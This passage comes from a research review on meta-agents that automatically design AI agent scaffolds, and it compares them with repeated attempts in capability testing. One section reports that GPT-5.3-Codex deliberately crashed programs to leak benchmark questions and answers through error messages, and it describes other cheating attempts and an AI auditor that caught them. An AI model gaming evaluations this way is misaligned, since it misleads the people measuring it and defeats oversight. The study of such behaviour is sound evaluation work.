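Live-SWE-agent adds tools to its scaffold while working on a task, without a separate search. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that only lets the model run shell commands. The prompt allows the model to write its own tools as small scripts, and after every step the model gets a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. One model wrote an editing tool that warns when the text to replace does not exist, whereas the standard shell command would fail silently. Another tool displayed library catalog files in readable form, which was useful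 for one bug but hardly any others.

On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 70.6 to 75.4 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 74.2 to 77.4 percent, at little extra cost. On the 60-task sample, the agent solved 65 percent, seven tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, although Xia and colleagues took the older system's score from earlier work instead of rerunning it. The reminder after each step seems to matter. On 50 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 percent without tool-making, 64 percent with only the initial instruction, and 76 percent with both the instruction and the reminders.

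Weaker models did not benefit. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44 to 14 percent because it did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A tester who gave every model this scaffold would badly underestimate some of them. The score also depends on two abilities, repairing software and building tools. Xia and colleagues regard that as an advantage, but it makes a low score harder to interpret.

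### How Meta-Harness searches

Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, returns to searching over many tasks and gives the meta-agent much more to read. Its procedure is as follows.

1. A person supplies the target model, a search set with a scorer, one or more starting scaffolds, and a short instruction file. The file tells the meta-agent where to put new scaffolds, how to inspect old ones, and which files it may not touch.
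2. The program runs the target model in each starting scaffold on the search set. For each scaffold it saves a folder with the source code, the scores and the full transcripts.
3. The meta-agent looks through these folders with ordinary file-search commands. No rule tells it which earlier scaffold to build on.
4. It decides on a likely cause of failure and writes one or more new scaffolds, each a single Python file. The change may be a small repair or a complete rewrite.
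5. The program checks that each new scaffold has the required interface, runs the valid ones on the search set, and saves the results in new folders.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat. A typical run takes 20 rounds, produces about 60 scaffolds and finishes within a few hours.
7. The program keeps the scaffolds that offer the best tradeoffs, for instance between accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read, and measures them on held-out tasks.

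The meta-agent in these experiments was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. Testing one scaffold in that setting could produce 10 million tokens of records. By comparison, Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA, the prompt optimizer that learns from failures, worked with about 8,000 tokens per candidate.

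They tested whether all this material helps on a text classification problem, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the target. With only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, the best scaffold reached 41.3 percent on the search set. Adding model-written summaries did not help (38.7 percent), but with the full transcripts the best scaffold reached 56.7 percent. Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompt optimizers seemed to learn little from individual answers. The explanation may be that a scaffold has more faults that show up only in the details, such as an early decision about what to store that causes a mistake many steps later.

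On held-out tasks, the winning scaffold scored 48.6 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for ACE, the best hand-designed scaffold. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent. On a chemistry dataset, the winning scaffold did slightly worse than ACE.

Records of a search on Terminal-Bench 2 show that the meta-agent used its history to diagnose failed proposals. Its first proposals combined structural repairs with changes to the prompt, and they lowered the score. The meta-agent then suggested that the prompt change they shared was to blame, and tested the structural repairs separately. It eventually tried a safer change that added to the scaffold without altering the existing parts, and this produced the best scaffold of the run. METR's guidelines expect human testers to make this kind of diagnosis.

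That scaffold let Opus 4.6 solve 76.4 percent of the tasks. Terminus-KIRA, the best hand-built scaffold among the starting points, scored 74.7 percent, so the search added between one and two tasks out of 89. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search produced a scaffold that scored 37.6 percent, compared with 33.7 for Terminus-KIRA and 35.5 for the next-best scaffold on the leaderboard. One hand-built scaffold, ForgeCode, beat Meta-Harness with Opus 4.6, scoring 81.8 percent, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code.

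These Terminal-Bench scores are probably somewhat too high, because the search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split and that the human teams on the leaderboard also tune on it. They checked the scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. That check would catch memorized answers but would not correct for selecting a scaffold that scored well by chance. AHE's gain from 69.7 to 77.0 percent has the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, which AHE had not tuned on, its scaffold raised the score only from 75.2 to 75.6 percent.

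Unlike Meta-Harness, AHE requires the meta-agent to list, with every edit, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks the edit might break. The next round compares the list with the results and undoes edits that failed. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate of random guessing. The meta-agent was much worse at predicting damage, and listed only 11 percent of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A meta-agent that cannot predict what an edit will break has to run the whole search set after each change, and a single task can take millions of tokens.

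### The Meta-Agent Challenge

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary coding agents can build scaffolds without a specially designed search procedure like those of Lee and colleagues and Lin, Liu and colleagues. Their benchmark gives the coding agent, called the meta-agent, a sandbox, a set of development tasks, a service that scores its work on them, and a time limit. The meta-agent must write a program that solves tasks by calling a fixed target model. The organizers then run that program on a hidden test set.

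The challenge covers five domains. Meta-agents get 12 hours each for mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, with Qwen3-8B as the target model. They get 24 hours each for software repair on SWE-bench Verified and command-line tasks on Terminal-Bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. Each meta-agent made three attempts per domain. Of the 39 combinations of meta-agent and domain, only 5 beat the average of the human baseline.

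The meaning of that figure depends on the human baseline. For software repair and Terminal-Bench, Lu and colleagues name two scaffolds that people engineered, Terminus-2 and OpenHands. For mathematics, science and programming, neither the main text nor the appendix defines the human baseline. It is most likely the "Naive Agent," the only other baseline they describe, which uses standard prompting without optimization and which they call a lower bound.

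If so, three of the five wins were narrow and came against a scaffold nobody had tried to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won in mathematics by three problems out of 60, and Claude Opus 4.6 won in mathematics and in programming by less than one problem each. Only two of 18 combinations beat the better human-engineered scaffold.

The failures also become more serious. In 18 of 21 combinations, the meta-agent would have scored higher on average by submitting the standard prompt. Some of these losses can be avoided by keeping the starting scaffold unless a new one beats it on the tasks available for the search, as *HERO* (2026) did when it ran Meta-Harness on four benchmarks of its own. *HERO* used the released code's search loop and selection procedure, but adapted the data loading and replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5 as the meta-agent. Another team can therefore at least set up this kind of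 search without rebuilding it.

The next table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs in the two domains with engineered baselines. All the scaffolds used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Who built the scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People (Terminus-2) | 0.637 ± 0.030 | 0.326 ± 0.019 |
| People (OpenHands) | 0.544 ± 0.008 | 0.285 ± 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.609 ± 0.064 | 0.393 ± 0.034 |
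| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.443 ± 0.201 | 0.262 ± 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.323 ± 0.173 | 0.345 ± 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.245 ± 0.226 | 0.183 ± 0.034 |

Opus 4.7's win on Terminal-Bench is the strongest result for automation in the challenge. It won by about six tasks, and all three of its attempts beat all three runs of Terminus-2. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.7 lost to Terminus-2 on average but beat OpenHands, so an outside tester using OpenHands would have done better to let Opus 4.7 write the scaffold.

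A third of all combinations had a standard deviation above 0.1, while the largest among the human baselines was 0.053. Sonnet 4.6's three science agents scored 0.565, 0.585 and zero. Lu and colleagues treat this as a sign that meta-agents are unreliable. That seems right, but the comparison is uneven because the human figure comes from running one finished scaffold three times, while the meta-agents built a new scaffold each time. Nobody measured how much results differ when three engineers each build a scaffold from scratch. A tester can also reduce the risk by commissioning several scaffolds and picking the one with the best development score, as long as that score predicts the test score well.

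### What the successful designs had in common

The best scaffolds in the Meta-Agent Challenge were simple. In the three reasoning domains, the top scaffolds drew several answers in parallel and took a majority vote. They varied the prompts so the answers would not all repeat the same mistake, let the model run code, and adjusted the work to the time remaining. None used the elaborate tree searches or teams of planners and workers found in much of the research literature.

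Some of this came from the meta-agents' instructions. The instruction file for the mathematics domain, reproduced in the appendix, already contains advice to generate several solutions and vote, turn mathematics into code, check answers in a loop, start simple, and study errors. Someone with experience of elicitation had evidently put some of that experience into the task description.

In software repair and on Terminal-Bench, the best scaffolds were plain loops in which the model picks a tool, gets the result and picks again. Opus 4.7's best software-repair agent searched the code for names from the bug report before the model started work, and it blocked edits to test files. When the model indicated that it had finished, the scaffold checked for an empty change or a syntax error and returned any problem to the model. The best Terminal-Bench agent had a special tool for writing files, so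 that the shell wouldn't corrupt unusual characters, and it prompted the model once, at the end, to confirm that it had met every requirement.

Many of these features fix what METR calls spurious failures, such as submitting unchecked work or corrupting a file through a quoting error. Melcer and colleagues suspected that optimized prompts do much the same.

Poor runs often settled on an early design and then spent hours repairing small faults in it. Some meta-agents ignored time limits. Several scaffolds scored zero because they timed out without saving partial answers. Successful runs tended to last longer and wait longer between tests, while the number of tests hardly predicted the result. These correlations are across different models, so they don't prove that a given meta-agent would improve if it tested less often.

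### Meta-agents that go after the answers

An optimizer may find ways to raise a score without improving the scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex did this in the science domain while Lu and colleagues were still developing the benchmark. The scoring service ran each submitted program on the development questions and, if the program crashed, returned the full error message. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote programs that crashed deliberately and put one question, with its answer, into the error message. By repeating this, it collected all 591 development questions and their answers.

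In the main experiments, an auditing program flagged five trials for attempted cheating, at least three of them by GPT-5.3-Codex and at least one by Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the attempts raised a test score. The test answers were in a separate container, and the password for the test set arrived only after the meta-agent had finished. All calls to the target model also went through a gateway that enforced the limits.

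The auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, which read the code and logs of every trial. To test the auditor, Lu and colleagues ran eight trials in which the meta-agent had no working access to the target model and so had a strong incentive to break the rules. Seven trials contained clear violations, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight. Because the test covered only eight extreme cases, it provides little evidence of how well the auditor would spot a subtle violation.

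In a capability test, a scaffold that contained stolen answers would make the target model look more capable than it is, and a tester who measured performance only on the search set would not notice. Lin, Liu and colleagues took similar precautions with AHE, whose meta-agent can't edit the scorer, switch to another model or increase the target's reasoning budget.

### Evolved scaffolds against specialist ones

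The Meta-Agent Challenge asks for a separate agent in each domain, whereas *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve a single scaffold for three domains: information search, office tasks and general assistance. The target model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each meta-agent had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds, received results on 160 tasks, and was then tested on 448 others. Three human-built scaffolds, one for each domain, served as the comparison.

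| Scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Human-engineered | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The two best meta-agents came within two points of the human specialists overall. This is better than most results in the Meta-Agent Challenge, but nearly 80 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from the search tasks. The starting scaffold had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol built them, as any engineer would have done first. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines whether such gains bring out ability the model already had or extend what it can do, by comparing scaffolds before and after a Meta-Harness search over repeated attempts.

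On the office tasks, where the starting scaffold was already adequate, no meta-agent gained more than 3.3 points and none matched the human scaffold. Huang and colleagues think these tasks need specialized procedures that are hard to discover. On the general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max beat the human scaffold by two tasks out of 64. Huang and colleagues call this a milestone, but with such a small lead and only one run of each meta-agent, the result is better described as a tie.

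The choice of tasks may also favor the evolved scaffolds. Huang and colleagues had four models evolve a variety of scaffolds, then kept the tasks on which better scaffolds tended to do better. Three of those models later competed and took the first three places. The kinds of improvement these models make raise scores on tasks chosen this way, and the choice of scaffold affects those scores more than it would on ordinary tasks.

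GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold sorts tasks by type and gives each type its own prompt and tools, and it treats even the two office benchmarks differently. Its planning and checking components remained basic, and Huang and colleagues observe that the model reacted to overall scores more than it worked out why tasks failed. The overall score can also rise while performance on some tasks falls sharply. With GLM-5.2 as the target model, Qwen3.7-Max's scaffold raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

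Running the meta-agent has become much cheaper since the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, but GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 points for less than $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 39.1 for less than a dollar. These figures exclude the cost of running the target model on the tasks, which could be much higher for a demanding capability test.

### When a few examples are all there is

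An outside tester who studies a new kind of dangerous capability may have only a handful of practice tasks. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to that situation. It contains 25 tasks in which a coding agent builds a new agent from a written description, adds features to an existing one, or improves a working one. For the first two kinds, the coding agent sees two example cases, and the final evaluation uses six hidden ones. The paper tests GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek models and a small Qwen model, all in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

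The five improvement tasks are the nearest to elicitation. If the starting agent scores $J_0$ out of 100 on held-out tasks and the revised agent scores $J_1$, the result is the share of the remaining gap that the revision closes:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{J_1 - J_0}{100 - J_0}.$$

An improvement from 60 to 70 would count as 25. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average, 4.7. In 13 of the 25 runs, the final agent scored higher than the starting agent. It scored lower in nine and the same in three. The gains were again clearest in web search, where four of the five models improved the agent.

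The revised agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the cases visible during development, but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that recognized task categories by keyword and followed a fixed recipe for each. That agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. Selecting the best of many prompts also inflates scores, but the problem here goes further because the meta-agent writes its code to fit the visible cases.

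When the coding agents had to build an agent from scratch, the best average score was 19.1 out of 100. More than half of the hidden-case runs that Wang and colleagues traced failed a basic validity check, mostly because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code did not reveal these failures. A judge model's ratings of the source code barely differed between agents that later scored zero (44.2 on average) and the others (45.8), leaving aside the small Qwen model. A tester therefore has to run a generated scaffold on fresh tasks before trusting it, even if the code looks complete.

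Wang and colleagues did not have people do the same tasks, so the low scores don't show that human engineers would have done better with two examples. On two of the building tasks, going from no examples to two raised the average by about 30 points, but going from two to four did not raise it further.

### Whether a stronger optimizer is enough

Lee and colleagues believe that their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply. The Meta-Agent Challenge provides some support for this, since replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 raised the average score from 0.262 to 0.393 on Terminal-Bench and from 0.443 to 0.609 on SWE-bench Verified. But GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not lead consistently in *AgentSWE*. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks three times each, the much smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash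 matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on average in all three groups.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest optimizers from OpenAI and Anthropic in these studies, and both companies have since released stronger models. Given the trend among Anthropic's models, the newer models could plausibly close the small remaining gap in *Evo-Bench*. It is less clear that they would stop overfitting to a few examples, since both strong and weak models commonly did so.

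In the Meta-Agent Challenge and the main *Evo-Bench* experiments, strong meta-agents mostly worked on weaker target models. A tester with a new frontier model usually has no stronger model to use as the optimizer. Several experiments used the same model as both optimizer and target. In *Evo-Bench*, GLM-5.2 started from a bare scaffold and raised its own score on held-out tasks from 38.0 to 48.4. AHE gained 7.3 points with GPT-5.4, also from a bare scaffold, and Meta-Harness gained 1.7 points with Opus 4.6 from a good one. These last two gains were measured on the tasks used for the search. As with prompts, the quality of the starting point seems to account for much of the difference in gains.

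The meta-agent's performance also depends on the scaffold it runs in. On one *AgentSWE* improvement task, GPT-5.6 Sol made the agent worse when using Codex (−14.9) and better when using Pi, an open-source alternative (33.8). These are single runs, and repeated runs varied widely. Still, a tester may have to close an elicitation gap in the meta-agent before using it to close one in the target model.

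## Scaffold search compared with repeated attempts

A meta-agent looking for a better scaffold runs the target model on the same tasks many times. A tester could instead use those runs to attempt each task repeatedly with the original scaffold and keep the best answer. If that works equally well, the search adds nothing beyond what repeated attempts achieve, and a tester without engineering skill doesn't need the meta-agent.

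### What repetition achieves

Test-time scaling means spending more computation on running a finished model. The simplest form is to try the same task several times. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a task 15 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 80 percent of the time, since $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$.

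The formula holds for a single task, so putting a benchmark average in place of $p$ gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a set 30 percent of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is again 15 percent, but ten attempts per task raise the score only to 49 percent, because repetition doesn't help with the second half.

Testers usually estimate pass@k from a fixed number of recorded attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeeded, the usual estimate, which Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, also use, is

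$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the record all failed. With two successes in twelve attempts, pass@5 is 68 percent. Putting 2/12 into the first formula gives 60 percent, and on average this shortcut underestimates pass@k.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. The measure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Without a way to check, the user has to choose among $k$ answers.

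### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in the previous version. The target models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same bare scaffold with one shell tool and had the same budget of five rounds, with one attempt per task in each round.

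- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, has a meta-agent revise one scaffold that they share, and repeats. Wang and colleagues used AHE for this, but switched off the part that looks up scaffolds other people have already tuned for the benchmark.
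- Harness scaling revises the scaffold separately for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the methods had no access to the benchmark's unit tests. The model judged its own parallel attempts, and the other methods kept their last result. In another version, the methods could see whether each attempt passed. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
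|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original scaffold. Most of the decline came from GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. Wang and colleagues think a model's evaluation of its own work is too noisy to guide revisions to a whole scaffold.

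With tests, parallel sampling scores 82.0 on pass@1 and harness evolution scores 69.7, but the two numbers measure different things. In parallel sampling, the program runs the unit tests on all five answers and submits one that passes. The method therefore gets credit for every task it solved at least once, which is why its pass@1 and pass@5 are identical. Harness evolution uses the tests to select the scaffold with the best overall score, and that scaffold then makes one new attempt at each task. Most of the 12-point gap comes from checking the final answer with tests. On pass@5, where both methods get that benefit, the gap is 3 points.

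Harness evolution still does worse than repeated attempts, and the fairer comparison, which gives each scaffold one attempt, shows only a small gain. The evolved scaffold solved 69.7 percent of tasks and the original solved 67.6 percent, on the same tasks that had guided the search.

If the models had a 67.6 percent chance of solving every task, five parallel attempts would solve more than 99 percent of them. They solved 82 percent, so there must be a sizable group of tasks that the models rarely or never solve, even with repeated attempts. Parallel sampling gained 14 points when tests checked the answers, but only about 4 when the model had to pick its own best answer.

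Wang and colleagues then tested whether an evolved scaffold works on new tasks. They split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among scaffolds, and 34 for the final measurement. Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3 to 64.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4 to 53.0. The average across the three models was 63.2 percent before and after.

The edits were sensible. In harness evolution, the meta-agent added reminders about the time budget, shortened oversized tool output and stopped the model from finishing before it had produced the required files. In harness scaling, it mostly recorded facts about the specific task, such as which version of a program to install. A competent agent can usually rediscover such facts within one attempt, so having them written down saved time but rarely turned a failure into a success. Some hard tasks stayed unsolved whatever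 the meta-agent changed.

These results warrant some caution. With only 34 test tasks, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and ten tasks are a poor basis for choosing a scaffold. Five rounds is also a short search, although doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 did not help, as the evolved scaffold then scored 63.0 percent on the held-out tasks. Counting attempts also puts a reusable scaffold at a disadvantage, because a tester runs the search once and can then use the scaffold on any number of tasks, while the alternative requires five attempts on every task. This would matter more if the scaffold had been better on new tasks.

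### Where changing the scaffold did help

Harness scaling did much better on games. The first set was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Wang and colleagues compared sequential refinement in a fixed scaffold with a version that let the model write its own notes, tools and procedures as it played. Both versions could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The starting scaffold was already strong. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 in it before any changes, compared with only 4.6 in OpenAI's Codex.

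With self-written tools, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative gain of about 80 percent for each. The size of the gain partly reflects how ARC-AGI-3 keeps score. If a human needs $a_h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a_m$, the model gets

$$\min\!\left(1.15,\ (a_h/a_m)^2\right),$$

so a model that takes twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. The number of levels completed rose by a little under 40 percent for both models, which is still a large improvement.

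In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misread them as seven pixels wide when they were five. When it could only keep notes, it tried combinations for more than 1,400 actions and finished one level of six. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program to read the pixels exactly, discovered that symbols also match when rotated or reflected, and finished all six levels in 256 actions. More attempts would probably not have helped if the model had kept misreading the symbols.

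The second set was five games from EdgeBench, in which the agent spends 12 hours writing and improving a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated transport company. Revising the scaffold raised Opus 4.8's average score from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, a mean gain of about 11 percent. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the games.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the difference from Terminal-Bench. The games leave more room for improvement, they are unlike anything the models were trained on, and they constantly return detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that a model can solve.

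These experiments show that changing the scaffold can achieve something that another round of the same approach does not, when the model lacks a tool it needs and can discover this from feedback. They don't show that an evolved scaffold can be reused, because the model built its tools for one game at a time. They also didn't include parallel sampling, the strongest simple method on Terminal-Bench without tests.

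### Carrying a scaffold over to new tasks

Later methods try to stop the search from overfitting to the tasks it uses. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reject any edit that mentions a particular task or reacts to words that occur only in particular tasks. They also ask the model what it found awkward about the scaffold, and keep only the complaints that the transcript supports. GPT-5.4's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54 to 66 percent in five rounds, and Zhang and colleagues report that the scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. Their search started from a bare scaffold, which is the easiest kind to improve.

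Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, set a harder test, in which the search tasks and the final tasks come from different benchmarks. They also explain why good scaffolds are hard to improve. Let $p_0$ be the original success rate. Let $r$ be the share of failures that the new scaffold turns into successes, and $q$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The net change is

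$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q,$$

which is positive only if

$$q < \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,r.$$

If the original scaffold succeeds 24 percent of the time, a new one can break successes at three times the rate at which it repairs failures and still raise the overall success rate. If the original succeeds 73 percent of the time, the new one must break successes at less than 37 percent of the rate at which it repairs failures. A meta-agent that can't predict what its edits will break, as AHE's could not, may therefore do well when it starts from a bare scaffold and badly when it starts from a good one.

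TransHarness compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and has a model write a rule, which consists of advice and a condition for when to give it. One rule prompts the agent, once its tests have passed, to check whether they cover everything the task asked for. A second model reviews each rule. The program then replays the rules on old transcripts and discards those that would fire almost everywhere, or more often on successful attempts than on failed ones. The search used 300 transcripts from 100 software tasks, and the researchers froze the scaffold before testing it elsewhere.

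TransHarness raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 73.2 to 76.4 percent on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks from other code repositories. Meta-Harness, given the same starting scaffold and transcripts, gained 2.0 points on the search tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. The two methods repaired failures at similar rates, in 12.7 percent of all runs for Meta-Harness and 13.0 percent for TransHarness, but Meta-Harness broke successes in 16.8 percent of runs, compared with 9.7 percent for TransHarness.

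Some of this movement is chance, because a model that only sometimes solves a task can fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same scaffold. Self-Harness, another search method in the comparison, repaired 13.3 percent and broke 13.0 percent. Rerunning the original scaffold could plausibly give similar figures.

Any single gain from TransHarness may be luck. The 95 percent interval for the improvement on DeepSWE runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points. For the largest gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 89.9 to 95.5 percent, it runs from −1.1 to 12.4 points. However, all twelve combinations of model, starting scaffold and benchmark improved, including those that started from scaffolds that DeepSeek and other developers built for their own models. Chance is a less likely explanation for all twelve gains, although the combinations share tasks and so are not independent. The improvement is probably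 real but small, likely a few points.

The new scaffold's performance on DeepSWE depended heavily on the number of search tasks. It scored 3.2 points below the original with 25 tasks and 2.4 points below with 50, but 1.2 points above with 75 and 3.2 points above with 100. An outside tester with a few dozen practice tasks could easily end up with a worse scaffold than the one they started with. Xia and colleagues did not report what repeated attempts would have achieved on DeepSWE at the same cost.

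### Evolved scaffolds and ready-made ones

A tester who can't build a scaffold can have a model optimize one or download one ready-made. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare the two. The researchers gave five models, each working through two coding agents, a simple scaffold to improve on four sets of tasks. The optimizer could run the equivalent of four full passes over the development tasks and four over the validation tasks, but never saw the test tasks. They also ran five ready-made scaffolds with the same target model on the same test tasks.

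The reported gains are shares of the room for improvement, as in *AgentSWE*, and the table converts them back to success rates. "Average evolved" is the mean over the ten pairings of optimizer model and coding agent.

| Task set | Starting scaffold | Average evolved | Best evolved | Best ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34 | 62 | 76 | 73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed library) | 46 | 55 | 72 | 70 |
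| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24 | 34 | 46 | 61 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0 | 33 | 49 | 51 |

The starting scaffolds were deliberately plain, and the one for GAIA did not work at all, so large gains were unsurprising. The best evolved scaffolds roughly matched the best ready-made ones on three task sets, but on Terminal-Bench the best one trailed OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, by about 15 points. The average evolved scaffold was well behind the best ready-made one on every task set. Both "best" columns somewhat overstate performance because the scaffolds in them were selected by test score.

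No ready-made scaffold was best on every benchmark. OpenCode scored highest on Terminal-Bench, but its 43 percent on BrowseComp-Plus was below the plain starting scaffold's score. Mini-SWE-agent had the top score on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus and the lowest on GAIA. Trying five public scaffolds on practice tasks and keeping the best is therefore a useful search method. It requires little skill, and in these results it would usually have beaten using a meta-agent.

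Results also depended on the optimizer model. Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best of the five, and GPT-5.6 Terra often achieved no measurable gain. On OfficeQA, successive GPT releases captured from 3 to 49 percent of the available improvement, so better models may come closer to matching mature scaffolds. Optimizers that explored more kinds of change tended to do better. Optimizers that read more of the evaluation records did not tend to achieve higher gains, and only 7 of 111 runs requested detailed transcripts. Meta-Harness, by contrast, depended on full transcripts. Ursekar and colleagues did not vary access to transcripts experimentally, so the difference may lie in how the optimizers used them.

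### Repeated attempts in cyber testing

Cyber tasks suit repeated attempts because an attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked, much as unit tests checked the answers in the equal-budget study. An evaluation that allows only one attempt per task may therefore greatly understate the danger.

The right measure of risk depends on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can copy or reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from live systems that change after a failed attempt, for instance by locking an account. Pass@k is a reasonable measure of risk for targets that can be reset, but an attacker may get only one try at a live system, so pass@1 is more accurate there.

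Wei and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, measured what an attacker could achieve on a small budget. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model that is now old, on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high school students. The model solved 58 percent in a single attempt. They then allowed the attacker less than $36 of computing, which bought eight hours on one H100 AI chip. The attacker had no stronger model and no outside help.

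In the best method, the model reread each failed attempt and revised the task prompt before trying again, up to 15 times. This raised the score by more than 40 percent in relative terms, to above 81 percent. Plain repetition, with up to 33 attempts, did somewhat worse. The model also searched for a better scaffold for itself, which produced an improvement. But each round of that search took about two hours of chip time, so the budget covered only about three rounds, and repeated attempts were a better use of it.

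The 40 percent figure compares one attempt with many on puzzles whose answers can be checked perfectly, so it mostly measures how much repetition helps under ideal conditions. It is weak evidence about current models or professional targets. But it shows that a tester who reports only pass@1 can miss a large improvement that an attacker could get with almost no money or effort.

A tester can also let each attempt run longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and in these runs, as mentioned earlier, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after 10 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, and newer models made better use of the extra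 tokens than older ones.

An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per model. That is a lot for an academic group, but much less than it would cost to employ an engineer for several months.

A larger token budget can go toward longer attempts or more of them, and an average score does not show which is better. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The larger budget would also cover 25 of the short attempts. If the model has a 5 percent chance on every task, 25 short attempts would solve about 72 percent of them, compared with perhaps 30 percent for one long attempt. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 short attempts would leave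 the score at 5 percent. The tester needs results for individual tasks to tell which case applies.

Irregular chooses a budget using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high when each attempt has a tiny budget, because nearly all of them fail. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker gets the most for the money at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A tester who wants to find the most a model can do may need a larger budget.

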